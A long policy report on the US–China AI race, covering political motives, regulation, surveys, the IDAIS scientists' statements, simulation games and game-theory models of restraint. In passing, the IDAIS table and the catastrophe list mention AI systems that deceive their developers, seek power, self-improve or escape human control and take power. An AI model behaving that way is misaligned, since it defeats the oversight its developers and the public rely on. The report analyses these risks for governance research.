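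Altman and Amodei also make the moral claim. In a 2024 essay, Amodei described a coalition of democracies that would use its lead in AI to gain military superiority, then offer the benefits of AI to countries that joined it. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the dominance democracies had when the Soviet Union collapsed. The idea was already present in Washington in 2021, when Schmidt wanted "democratic allies in this competition", according to Datanami. OpenAI has also told the Trump administration that its policies could help AI built on democratic principles prevail over authoritarian AI.

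Many people who would never want an AI race still hope that, if someone must gain overwhelming power through AI, it will be a government that voters can remove. But that hope depends on the country remaining a democracy once it has such power over everyone else. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* points out that it is unclear whether the winner could even remain stable internally.

A government's choice of allies helps show which premises matter to it. If the political premise drove American policy, Washington would mind much less about a democratic ally getting ahead. Amodei's coalition is consistent with that premise, but Trump's boast about "leading everybody" and his choice of partners are not. Four days before his speech in Shenzhen, the United States and nine other countries, including the monarchies of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration on protecting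 sensitive technology and supply chains for SI. Vice President JD Vance did warn European governments in 2025 against partnering with authoritarian regimes on AI. But on the whole, the belief in democratic leadership seems to matter more to company leaders than to the current administration.

### How fear of the rival weakens rules at home

Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea that a country must drop its safeguards to win the race. Each government fears that the other will move faster, so each removes rules, and both end up more exposed to the same dangers. He argues that dropping safeguards is a mistake even for a country that cares only about its own security. He expects any lead to disappear quickly, and he denies that rules slow innovation much, because clear rules can reduce uncertainty for investors. The research behind this point comes largely from environmental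 regulation, and may not apply to a rule that delays an AI model by three months.

He has good evidence that American politicians use the argument. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing on the AI race in 2025, he said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Trump had already cancelled Biden's AI safety order, calling its requirements "onerous". Democrats also talk about winning. Senator Maria Cantwell said at the hearing, "we want to win against China". Altman asked there for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

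Abiri's argument is weaker for China. The main example is the 2023 rules on generative AI. Regulators dropped a blanket licensing requirement and an unrealistic demand for accuracy from their draft, but kept the security assessments and political controls. The wish to build a domestic industry would explain these changes just as well as fear of America does. Beijing has also since added rules on labelling and human-like chatbots. Abiri acknowledges that the evidence about Beijing is more circumstantial because outsiders cannot see its internal debates.

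Transformer reports a more direct sign that American rhetoric matters in China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when Washington released the Action Plan. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails. This is one remark, reported second-hand, but the effect is plausible because officials in Beijing who oppose new limits can quote the White House to support their case.

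When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in 2026 to call for cooperation on AI rules, the head of an advocacy group funded by Meta said that American lawmakers calling for regulation were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the "real threat to AI safety" was letting any other nation set the global standard. Yet the week after Sanders's event, the Wall Street Journal reported that Washington and Beijing were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side.

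### Who could deliver a slowdown

By September 2026 the companies disagreed about the race. Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supported a coordinated slowdown for safety, while Trump and his allies called their fears overblown or self-serving. Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*). A month earlier he had written about the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

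In 2023 Amodei told Congress that pausing American development would only hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values". In 2026 he asked for a slower pace, though with export controls to protect the democracies' lead. He still seems to hold the same belief about political systems, but it no longer led him to oppose slowing down. At least one prominent supporter of the race has therefore responded to danger as the self-interest explanation predicts, provided his side stays ahead. A sceptic could add that Anthropic, as one of the leading companies, had less to lose than most from a slower industry.

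Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI could each slow their own company's AI development, but neither can make Meta or xAI do the same. An agreement among competitors to develop more slowly could violate antitrust law unless the government approved it. Their companies' positions on slowing down are also mixed. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised over $100 million. It opposes policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority", an effect often attributed to a slowdown.

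Congress could make rules binding on every company, and public concern gives it some reason to. In September some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Democrats won both chambers on 3 November and will control the committees from January 2027. They can then summon executives, demand documents and put conditions on federal money. Passing a law is harder, since most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump can veto them. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, including many Republicans. Some Republicans might vote to override, since Fortune reports that much of Trump's movement favours AI regulation.

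Democratic control does not guarantee a majority for slowing down. Chuck Schumer, the party's leader in the Senate, said in 2023 that innovation "must be our north star" and warned that the Chinese Communist Party could leap ahead and write the rules. Many Democrats want testing and liability rules that would do little to slow development. State governments may act sooner, but they cannot negotiate limits with China. Semafor reported in May that OpenAI was seeking state regulation with the White House's approval, even though Trump had earlier threatened states that passed AI rules he disliked.

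Trump could make an executive agreement with Xi without asking Congress. He sometimes reverses himself, as he did when he signed an order in June that he had rejected in May. But he has said repeatedly that he won't give up the lead, so an agreement would probably have to let him say that America was still winning. The next president could drop an executive agreement in January 2029. A treaty would be harder to abandon, but it would need the support of two-thirds of the Senate.

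## Surveys, scientists' dialogues and simulation games

American politicians have some reason to slow AI down because many of their voters are worried about it. People in China seem much less worried. According to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, cited in Asterisk's *China's Last Bus*, more than 85 percent of Chinese respondents see AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45 percent of Americans. An Ipsos survey published in January 2022 found a similar gap, with 78 percent in China and 35 percent in the US, according to the Jamestown Foundation. The South China Morning Post's *Less than 10% of Chinese public worried about AI destroying jobs* (2026) reports that fewer than one in ten Chinese respondents to a 2026 University College London survey worried that AI would mean fewer jobs.

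These questions cover benefits and jobs, but not speed or catastrophe. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases but sees a one-in-twenty chance of disaster could honestly say that it does more good than harm and still want it to develop more slowly.

Corvino and Li (2024) asked more directly about risk and cooperation in *Survey*. In April 2024 they surveyed 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University, where many future officials and AI researchers study. About 80 percent agreed that AI would do more good than harm. But 60.7 percent thought AI would not be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperated, while 25.7 percent thought it would be safe either way. Of AI's possible harms, the students worried most about surveillance, followed by misinformation and existential risk.

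A student can think cooperation is necessary without wanting China to make concessions, and may see Washington as the obstacle. The survey also predates DeepSeek's R1 model and the incidents of 2026, so opinions may have changed.

### What the answers can show

Censorship limits what Chinese survey respondents have read about the dangers of AI, and it may make them careful about what they tell a stranger. The Party treats AI as central to modernisation, so criticising AI may feel like criticising policy. However, the students named surveillance, a sensitive subject in China, as their main worry. They apparently did not hide every awkward opinion, although some may have been thinking of surveillance by companies or foreign governments.

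Surveys that use online panels also miss people who are rarely online, who in China are often older or live in the countryside, and they probably over-represent people who like technology. These sampling problems and censorship probably do not explain the whole gap with the United States, but they make estimates of its exact size unreliable.

Asterisk points out that optimism and fear can also look the same from outside, and that many Chinese people lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s. Someone afraid of losing work may hurry to learn the new tools and tell a pollster that they are useful.

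American results depend on wording too. In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, showed 1,004 likely voters pairs of opposing statements about AI. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) reports that more than eight in ten supported human oversight, rejected "fast-and-loose development" and wanted companies held accountable for harm. Such pairs make it hard to express mixed feelings, and few people would choose carelessness over oversight. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of British and American opinion, found that sentiment was mixed, perhaps leaned toward concern, and varied between surveys.

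For this report, a better question would be whether Americans would accept slower development if China did not slow down. Their answers might depend on who they think is ahead. The South China Morning Post's *China’s AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows* (2026) reports that many people in a 2026 poll by the consultancy Public First thought Chinese models were leading, even in countries closely allied with the US.

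Public opinion also constrains the two governments differently. American voters can remove politicians, but this affects AI policy only if enough of them care about AI when they vote. Chinese citizens cannot vote their leaders out, and the Party controls much of what they read. But the leaders do fear unrest, and they would find mass layoffs harder to ignore than a poll. The Chinese government could therefore slow AI down despite public enthusiasm more easily than an elected government could, but the Chinese public is unlikely to demand a slowdown.

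### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Some Chinese scientists are much more worried than these surveys suggest. Many of their joint warnings come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings organised by the Safe AI Forum. Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Ya-Qin, the former Baidu president, founded the series in October 2023. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The group met for the fifth time in London in April 2026, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

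Most participants are academics, but IDAIS also lists signatories from companies and state bodies. ByteDance's head of research and the head of Zhipu signed the Beijing statement in 2024. Wei Kai of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, signed in Shanghai in 2025, as did Sam Bowman of Anthropic. Nobody from Alibaba or DeepSeek appears in the lists for 2023 to 2025. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a leading proponent of the view that China is not racing to AGI, also signed in Shanghai, so some of his Chinese contacts probably favour cooperation.

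The full London text is in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The table compares it with the statements of 2024 and 2025.

| Meeting | Main danger | Main requests | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, March 2024 | Loss of control and use as a weapon | Bans on AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its makers, or help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction | IDAIS |
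| Venice, September 2024 | Catastrophic risks that cross borders | Emergency agreements between states, safety guarantees from developers, funding for research on verification | IDAIS |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI that deceives its developers | Required safety tests, verifiable red lines with an international body to coordinate them, systems designed to be safe from the start | IDAIS |
| London, April 2026 | Cyber and biological attacks by criminals, terrorists and individuals | Thresholds for testing models and delaying their release, access controls, screening of orders for synthetic DNA | Tsinghua University |

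None of these statements includes a call for a general slowdown, though the Beijing bans would stop some kinds of development altogether. Alibaba's automated training runs in 2026 came close to the self-improvement that the Beijing signatories wanted to ban. The Venice signatories suggested enforcing their standards by making market access depend on compliance, according to the text in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*.

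The London statement focuses on misuse and mentions loss of control mainly as a later danger. The signatories expected people with very few resources to gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year. Governments should find it easier to cooperate against terrorists than to limit their own projects, because this requires less trust in each other's intentions. The proposals would still burden Chinese companies, because the signatories considered delays particularly important for open-weight models. They also wanted a "legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone".

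Some of the same people had already signed a stronger statement, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence and soon had almost 65,000 signatures. Yao signed it, and so did Zhang Ya-Qin, according to Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*. The institute also lists the company executive Peng Zhang, probably the head of Zhipu who had signed the Beijing statement. If so, he endorsed a ban on superintelligence while running a company that aims for AGI. An executive can want a rule that binds everyone and still compete while there isn't one, without being hypocritical. But signing also required little sacrifice from him, because no such ban was close to becoming law.

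### Advisers, or a sign of what Beijing allows

A few of the Chinese signatories are close to government. Fu Ying is a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua is an important outside adviser to the State Council, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Both belong, with Yao, to the China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition of existing institutions that represents China abroad and advises the government. Carnegie finds the association leaders' claim of government support credible but says the exact relationship is unclear. So these people can probably get officials to listen, but they do not make the decisions.

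A long list of Chinese warnings may represent only a small group of worried people, because the same names keep appearing. Xue, Yao and Zhang also sit on the steering committee of the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The two Chinese scientists who appeared with Senator Sanders were Xue and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who has signed several IDAIS statements. At that event, Zeng said that nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The institute (MIRI) wants a halt to superintelligence development and was looking for encouraging examples.

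All such meetings select for people who want to talk and, among Chinese participants, for those whose institutions let them. The same selection applies to the unnamed expert whose account of Party policy Kulacki relayed, since he was speaking at a Tokyo dialogue meant to build cooperation. A Chinese scientist who thinks the danger is exaggerated, or that China should race, has less reason to attend.

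The Beijing and Shanghai participants met senior Chinese officials after finishing their statements. In Beijing the officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, published by FAR.AI, whose chief executive was a signatory. The officials would probably have been polite to such distinguished guests whatever they thought of the proposals.

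State media also publish the scientists' warnings. Huanqiu, the Chinese-language site of the Party-run Global Times, reported the Shanghai statement, including its warning that systems smarter than people might escape human control. In February 2026 Zeng discussed the dangers of superintelligence with a People's Daily commentator in an article headlined "Better slow than sorry", published in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026). He argued that countries with advanced AI had a greater duty to prevent reckless development, according to the reprint in Macau Post Daily's *Superintelligence development*. In Global Times' *Trustworthiness key battleground in next phase of AI devt*, the chief scientist of a Chinese AI safety company warns that some models can already carry out attacks on their own.

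Chinese experts can evidently call for slower work on superintelligence, because Party newspapers would hardly print these arguments if the leadership had forbidden them. This does not mean that the leaders agree, since the articles also make China look responsible, and American companies, which are ahead, would lose the most from a halt.

More official groups of scientists have had priorities besides safety. In 2026 sixteen societies affiliated with the state-backed China Association for Science and Technology issued a joint document on AI governance. They wanted AI to be safe but also objected to "technological hegemony" and "exclusive 'small circles'", according to CoinGeek's *Chinese groups push for neutral global AI governance*. A few weeks earlier, the association had boycotted a major AI conference that refused papers from some Chinese scholars because of American sanctions.

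Chinese officials use some of the same language as the IDAIS scientists. In September 2026 the foreign ministry called for stronger safeguards to stop AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). The scientists may have influenced this, but the ministry was answering questions about warnings from American researchers and could have picked up the language from them. Beijing would provide better evidence of the scientists' influence if it adopted a proposal from their statements that cost Chinese companies money, such as compulsory testing before the release of open-weight models.

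### Intelligence Rising

Unlike survey respondents and signatories, who don't have to give anything up, players in a simulation game have to choose between safety and winning, even if only the game is at stake. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games of Intelligence Rising, which three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

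Players form four teams, usually of two or three people each. Two teams represent governments, such as the United States and China, and two represent technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. The teams negotiate, then each chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and decides what AI research to pursue. Each team commits to its choices without knowing the others', and can keep its own secret. The facilitator then works out all the results at the same time, using judgement, dice, and each team's budget and military, cyber and diplomatic strength. Research eventually leads to "radically transformative AI", which includes AGI. A team that deploys it must roll dice to find out whether it is safe.

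When research was public, the companies almost always raced each other. They told governments that safety mattered but often neglected it themselves. Teams agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly in only a few games, and usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity broke the agreement. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the side that was ahead to stop it. In almost every game, facilitators offered teams the chance to delay deploying the most advanced AI, but imminent safety concerns never led a team to do so.

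This is surprising because many of the players knew about the dangers. In at least ten games, more than half the players already worked in AI development or governance. Five games took place at effective altruism conferences, where many attendees work on AI risk. So knowing the dangers was not enough to make players wait. But nobody would really die if they took the risk, and a team that waits on the last turn never finds out whether it would have won. Some players paused earlier, before reaching AGI, and those games often ended better.

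The rules partly determined some of the results. The designers made companies race ahead unless governments acted early, and made technology advance faster than they expected it to in reality. American teams had to pass extra checks to nationalise a company, which helps explain why nationalisation was easier for China. After some agreements, the facilitator secretly asked each team whether it would comply or try to cheat, which may have given some players the idea. Cheating was harder if the teams had put effort into verification.

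In the simulation games, players representing China usually took safety seriously and were more predictable than those representing the United States. This is poor evidence about Beijing because the players were mostly European and American, and many were less comfortable playing Chinese roles. Of the 43 games, 34 were held in Europe or the United States, one in Singapore and eight entirely online. Players may have portrayed the China they expected or hoped for.

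The paper also relies largely on the memories of three people who helped design the game, ran it and then wrote about it. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the games and do not say exactly how often most events occurred. They saw players change their minds about AI, often becoming less certain about how it would develop, and note that surveys of AI experts show similar uncertainty. Their impressions of the players come from during and just after the games, so they do not show whether the changes lasted.

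The attacks by losing teams are the result most relevant to motive. Teams that were behind feared that the winner would impose its values on them or end their independence. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to believe that a good outcome often required an agreement letting both democratic and non-democratic governments keep their autonomy. Such an agreement could make losing less frightening and so weaken one reason to race, but the researchers could not see how to guarantee that the winner would keep its word. Serving officials from both countries could show better than these players whether either government would believe such a promise.

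## Models of when a self-interested state would choose restraint

Whether a government should believe a rival's promise to hold back depends partly on what the rival would gain by breaking it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is one way to analyse that incentive. A modeller gives each side a payoff for every combination of choices and assumes that each side picks the option with the higher payoff, given what it expects the other to do. Nobody has measured these payoffs for AI, so no model can predict what Washington or Beijing will do. But a model can show which of a government's beliefs would have to change, and by how much, before restraint made sense to it.

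### One game with two orderings

Suppose two states must each choose between racing and restraint. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state prefers racing alone, then joint restraint, then a joint race, and finally restraint alone. *Against racing to AGI* gives these outcomes 4, 3, 2 and 0 points to show how supporters of racing see the situation. Racing brings a state 4 points instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races. Each state therefore races whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with 2 points when joint restraint would have given them 3.

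The game becomes a trust dilemma if a state prefers joint restraint to racing alone. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that this better describes a race to superintelligence. In its example, a state gets 10 points from joint restraint, 2 from racing alone, 1 from a joint race and 0 from holding back alone. Each state now does best by matching its rival. Joint restraint and a joint race can therefore both last, because neither state gains by changing course alone (a Nash equilibrium). With these points, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

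The two camps disagree about whether a state would rather race alone or see both sides hold back. If racing were safe, a selfish state would prefer to race alone. Racing alone becomes less attractive as it becomes more likely to end in a catastrophe that also harms the state doing it.

### A worked illustration

The numbers in this example are invented. Joint restraint is worth 0 to each state, winning the race is worth 10, and losing it is worth −10. A catastrophe, such as losing control of a superintelligent system, is worth −100 to each. If both states race, they are equally likely to win. The chance of catastrophe is r, whether one state races or both do.

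A state that races alone wins with probability 1 − r and suffers the catastrophe with probability r. Its expected payoff is 10(1 − r) − 100r, or 10 − 110r. A state that holds back while the other races expects −10(1 − r) − 100r, or −10 − 90r. If both race, the expected gains from winning and losses from losing cancel out, which leaves −100r.

| What happens | Payoff to the state | If r is 5% | If r is 20% |
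|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone | 10 − 110r | 4.5 | −12 |
| It holds back alone | −10 − 90r | −14.5 | −28 |
| Both race | −100r | −5 | −20 |

If the other state shows restraint, restraint yields 0 and racing yields 10 − 110r, so restraint is the best reply when r is above 10/110, or about 9.1 percent. Below that threshold, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above it, the game is a trust dilemma, because racing is still the best reply to racing. For example, when r is 20 percent and the other state races, racing yields −20 and restraint yields −28.

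A state in a trust dilemma has to estimate the probability, p, that its rival will hold back. When r is 20 percent, restraint has an expected payoff of −28(1 − p) and racing has an expected payoff of −12p − 20(1 − p). These are equal when 20p = 8, so the state should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 40 percent likely to do the same. The more dangerous a government thinks racing is, the less it has to trust its rival. Theminimum probability is (1 − r)/(10r), which is 90 percent when r is 10 percent but only 23 percent when r is 30 percent.

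Ideology can change the payoffs. Suppose a government thinks defeat would be as bad as the catastrophe, so that losing is worth −100. At r = 20 percent, holding back alone now brings −100 however the race ends. In a joint race, the average of winning and losing is −45, so the payoff is 0.8 × (−45) − 20, or −56. Racing alone still brings −12. Restraint is worth choosing when −100(1 − p) is at least −12p − 56(1 − p), or 56p ≥ 44. The government now needs to be about 79 percent sure that its rival will also hold back.

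The threshold stays at 9.1 percent because it depends only on the values of winning and catastrophe. A government that dreads defeat could still accept joint restraint, but it would need far more assurance that its rival would also hold back. Placing a higher value on winning does raise the threshold. If winning is worth 50, perhaps because officials expect lasting dominance, the threshold becomes 50/150, or 33 percent. At r = 20 percent, that government would race even if it were certain that its rival would not.

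Trust matters less if a second racer makes catastrophe more likely. With a loss again valued at −10 and a 20 percent risk from one racer, holding back alone brings −28. If the second racer adds x to the risk, a joint race brings −100(0.2 + x), or −20 − 100x, which is worse than −28 once x is above 0.08. A state should therefore hold back whatever its rival does if the second racer adds more than 8 percentage points. The increase could be that large. If both projects ran to completion, each with an independent 20 percent chance of disaster, the combined chance would be 36 percent, an increase of 16 points. But if losing is worth −100, no amount of added risk is enough, because even a certain catastrophe is no worse than holding back alone.

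### Hostility and information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the earliest formal models of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first AI, which is assumed to be very powerful, so every team wants to finish first. Each team has a given level of capability and can go faster by relaxing its safety precautions (EA Forum, *AI race*).

The abstract of *Racing to the precipice* reports that more teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. It also reports that the danger rises as teams know more about each other, which it describes as surprising. A plausible reason is that a team that learns it is only just behind can see that a small cut in safety could put it ahead.

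*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) looks more closely at information. In its model, states race to deploy a dangerous military technology, and a disaster would affect them all. Each state trades safety against performance. The races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of victory.

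Emery-Xu and colleagues found that revealing capabilities can increase or reduce the danger, because states compete less when they learn they are far apart but have more reason to cut corners when they learn they are close. Estimates of the American lead over China differ widely, so an accurate, widely believed measurement might either calm the race or speed it up.

Hostility also affects how the trailing state behaves. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe ask when states deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard avoids the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A capable laggard that sees its rival as a bitter enemy has more reason to take the risk. In the worked illustration, too, a government that dreads defeat needs much more trust before it will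 hold back.

### Whether victory would be worth having

Katzke and Futerman accept that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and argue that this is a reason not to race. For the advantage to be decisive, the gain in military power must come too suddenly for rivals to keep pace, and it must overcome nuclear deterrence. They also assume that states know this and act rationally to survive.

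If all this is true, China would have reason to see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the project was finished. The United States could also lose control of a system that, by assumption, can defeat the armies of great powers. Even if it kept control, the few people in charge of the system could use it to take power at home.

War and loss of control would be disasters for almost any government, but a leader who expects to be among the few people in charge may not see concentrated power as a harm. The argument also has little force against someone who expects AI to bring large but gradual advantages. Katzke and Futerman say that the United States can pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. The Trump administration's Action Plan is closer to the first approach, so their paper is a stronger argument against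 a crash programme to build superintelligence than against stated American policy.

The paper also gives an example in which a rational state races despite the danger. In it, American officials think they have a 10 percent chance of losing control if they build superintelligence. If they don't build it, they see a 20 percent chance that China will, which they consider equally bad. Building therefore looks safer, although it puts everyone at risk. The decision would change if officials put the chance of a Chinese project below 10 percent, or if building added more than 10 percentage points of risk from war. The example leaves out that risk, even though the paper treats war as a main danger.

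*Against racing to AGI* lists five kinds of catastrophe, which it defines as an event that kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad:

- AGI with the wrong goals takes power.
- Someone who controls AGI misuses it.
- A state starts a war to stop its rival from getting AGI.
- Repeated disruptions weaken society until it collapses.
- People gradually hand over power to AI systems.

These risks rest on different assumptions, so doubting one gives little reason to doubt the rest. Five independent risks of 2 percent each would combine to 9.6 percent, just over the threshold in the worked example. But r should include only the risks that restraint would avoid. That may exclude the risk of people gradually handing over power to AI, which could happen even if AI developed slowly.

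The paper concedes that a state may be justified in racing if its opponent is certain to race, but argues that such certainty is implausible and that a state can influence what its opponent does. The illustration treated p as simply a guess about the rival. But if an American build-up makes China more likely to race, a decision to race lowers p and helps create the situation that would justify racing.

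Rendall and colleagues make a similar case without equations. They argue that a state that races risks losing to its rival, provoking a war, or losing control of AI. Building AGI is quicker without regard for safety, so the least careful developers may succeed first. A race also leaves less time for research on alignment (getting AI to do what people want). Even responsible developers will disagree about what is safe, and a single reckless one could cause a catastrophe for everyone. Two-player models leave this problem out, though a 2020 survey they cite found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries.

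Rendall and colleagues also suggest that states share solutions to alignment problems, which would need little trust. In the illustration, if the risk from a rival's race fell from 20 to 10 percent, a state that holds back would get −19 instead of −28. But safety research can also make racing more tempting. If it cut the risk to 5 percent for everyone, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma and both states would race. Each would get −5, which is better than a joint race at 20 percent but worse than joint restraint.

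### How bad a catastrophe would have to be

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how severe a catastrophe must be before a moratorium on superintelligence serves a state's own interests. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. Leonard Dung co-wrote this paper, *Against racing to AGI* and the paper by Rendall and colleagues, so the three papers are not independent support for restraint.

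In the model, a leader and a laggard each choose to pause or race. Racing improves a state's chance of beating a rival that pauses, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. A safe victory is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. C is the harm from a catastrophe, measured on the same scale. The model also includes σ, the uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. A high σ makes the better-equipped state less sure of winning.

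Let P be a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice, s the chance that a racer's victory is safe (0.85), and B = (1 − s)/σ. A state should pause in reply to a pause if C is at least

W(1 − e^(−B))(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1.

It should pause even against a racer if C is at least

sW(e^B − 1)(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1.

For equal rivals, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, these thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. Both states race if the harm from a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times the value of a safe victory. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a trust dilemma, and above 8.9 both pause without needing to trust each other. The harm in the worked illustration would be 4.5 on this scale, which puts the states in the trust dilemma. In the earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the harm from a catastrophe could not exceed 1, which helps explain why that model left so little room for restraint.

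Both thresholds fall if losing is less terrible or victory is less certain. They are about 0.8 and 5.9 when W is 0.7, and about 0.8 and 2.2 when W is 1 and σ is 0.2. A government that doubts whether superintelligence is possible might therefore pause more readily than one that is sure it can be built.

In the model, the leader may also pause while the laggard races. If the leader would win 95 percent of the time when both make the same choice, it pauses at almost any cost of catastrophe, C, but the laggard responds by racing unless C is above about 3.9.

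This result depends on an odd feature of the model. When both states "pause", they still race, but carefully, and one of them wins safely. A leader with a 95 percent chance of winning therefore gives up almost nothing by agreeing. Under a real moratorium, nobody would build superintelligence while it lasted, and the laggard might catch up in other ways. The model therefore overstates how willing the leader would be to pause, which matters because Trump has repeatedly refused to give up the American lead.

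Roussel and colleagues also argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising. They cite a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, and the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, which 28 countries signed later that year. They also cite the safety institutes that governments then set up, and Biden's executive order on AI safety. But most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and Trump has since cancelled Biden's order. None of it measures how governments weigh a catastrophe against victory, so it only weakly supports the claim that a moratorium is closer than people assume.

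### Slowing down and speeding up again

Real governments can slow down, watch their rival and speed up again. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this with two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from a full stop to a maximum. Safety advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm can develop AI at full speed. Disaster can strike only while the most advanced AI is ahead of safety, and it ends both firms' profits for good. Firms that "pace" keep their AI level with safety instead of stopping.

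The result depends on the risk of racing, measured as the average rate of disaster over a race that starts level with safety. Let g be the speed of safety progress as a share of the maximum speed, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. If the risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), permanent pacing cannot last. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing can last but a strategy of always racing cannot. Between these values either can last, so the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other.

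With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety advances at nine-tenths of full speed, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety progress helps restraint in this model but can undermine it in the worked illustration, because firms that pace can move almost as fast as racers when safety advances quickly, while states in the illustration must give up racing entirely.

A firm that is ahead has to let its rival catch up before they can pace together. In one of the paper's examples, a firm with a small lead slows down while its rival always races. The leader earns 0.3396 for each unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had kept racing. Slowing down loses it about 1.5 percent, which is enough to make racing the better choice. If AI is far ahead of safety, the leader races forever because it would lose too much by waiting. A government that thinks safety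 research is hopelessly behind might reason the same way, although an outsider could see the same gap as the best reason to stop.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. If firms can hide new models for a while, one of them can build up a lead before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing then lasts only if models stay hidden for a short enough time. Fudenberg and Koh therefore favour transparency about unreleased models. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman find that information increases danger, but in their model each team chooses only once, and a team that learns the race is close may gamble. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep choosing, so one that learns its rival has sped up can respond, which gives the rival less reason to cheat.

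Fudenberg and Koh say in a footnote that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Restraint could be harder to sustain between states than in their model, where nobody wins outright and a firm that discovers cheating can always start racing again. If superintelligence gave one state a decisive advantage, the other might respond too late. But governments should also be more willing to slow down, because they could lose their whole country in a disaster, while the firms in the model lose only their future profits.

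### How real leaders may differ

Leaders may put the risk near zero. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it. In the worked illustration, evidence that raises a leader's estimate from 1 to 8 percent does not change the decision, but a further rise to 10 percent can. A government that carries on after an alarming incident may therefore have raised its estimate of the risk, but not by enough to make it act.

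Experts do not agree on how large the risk is. Roussel and colleagues chose 15 percent for the risk from racing. They cite a survey of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of disasters such as human extinction, and they note that median estimates for extinction alone are often around 5 percent. A leader who reads these surveys could put the risk above or below the illustration's 9.1 percent threshold. The surveys also do not cover how much of the danger a pause would remove.

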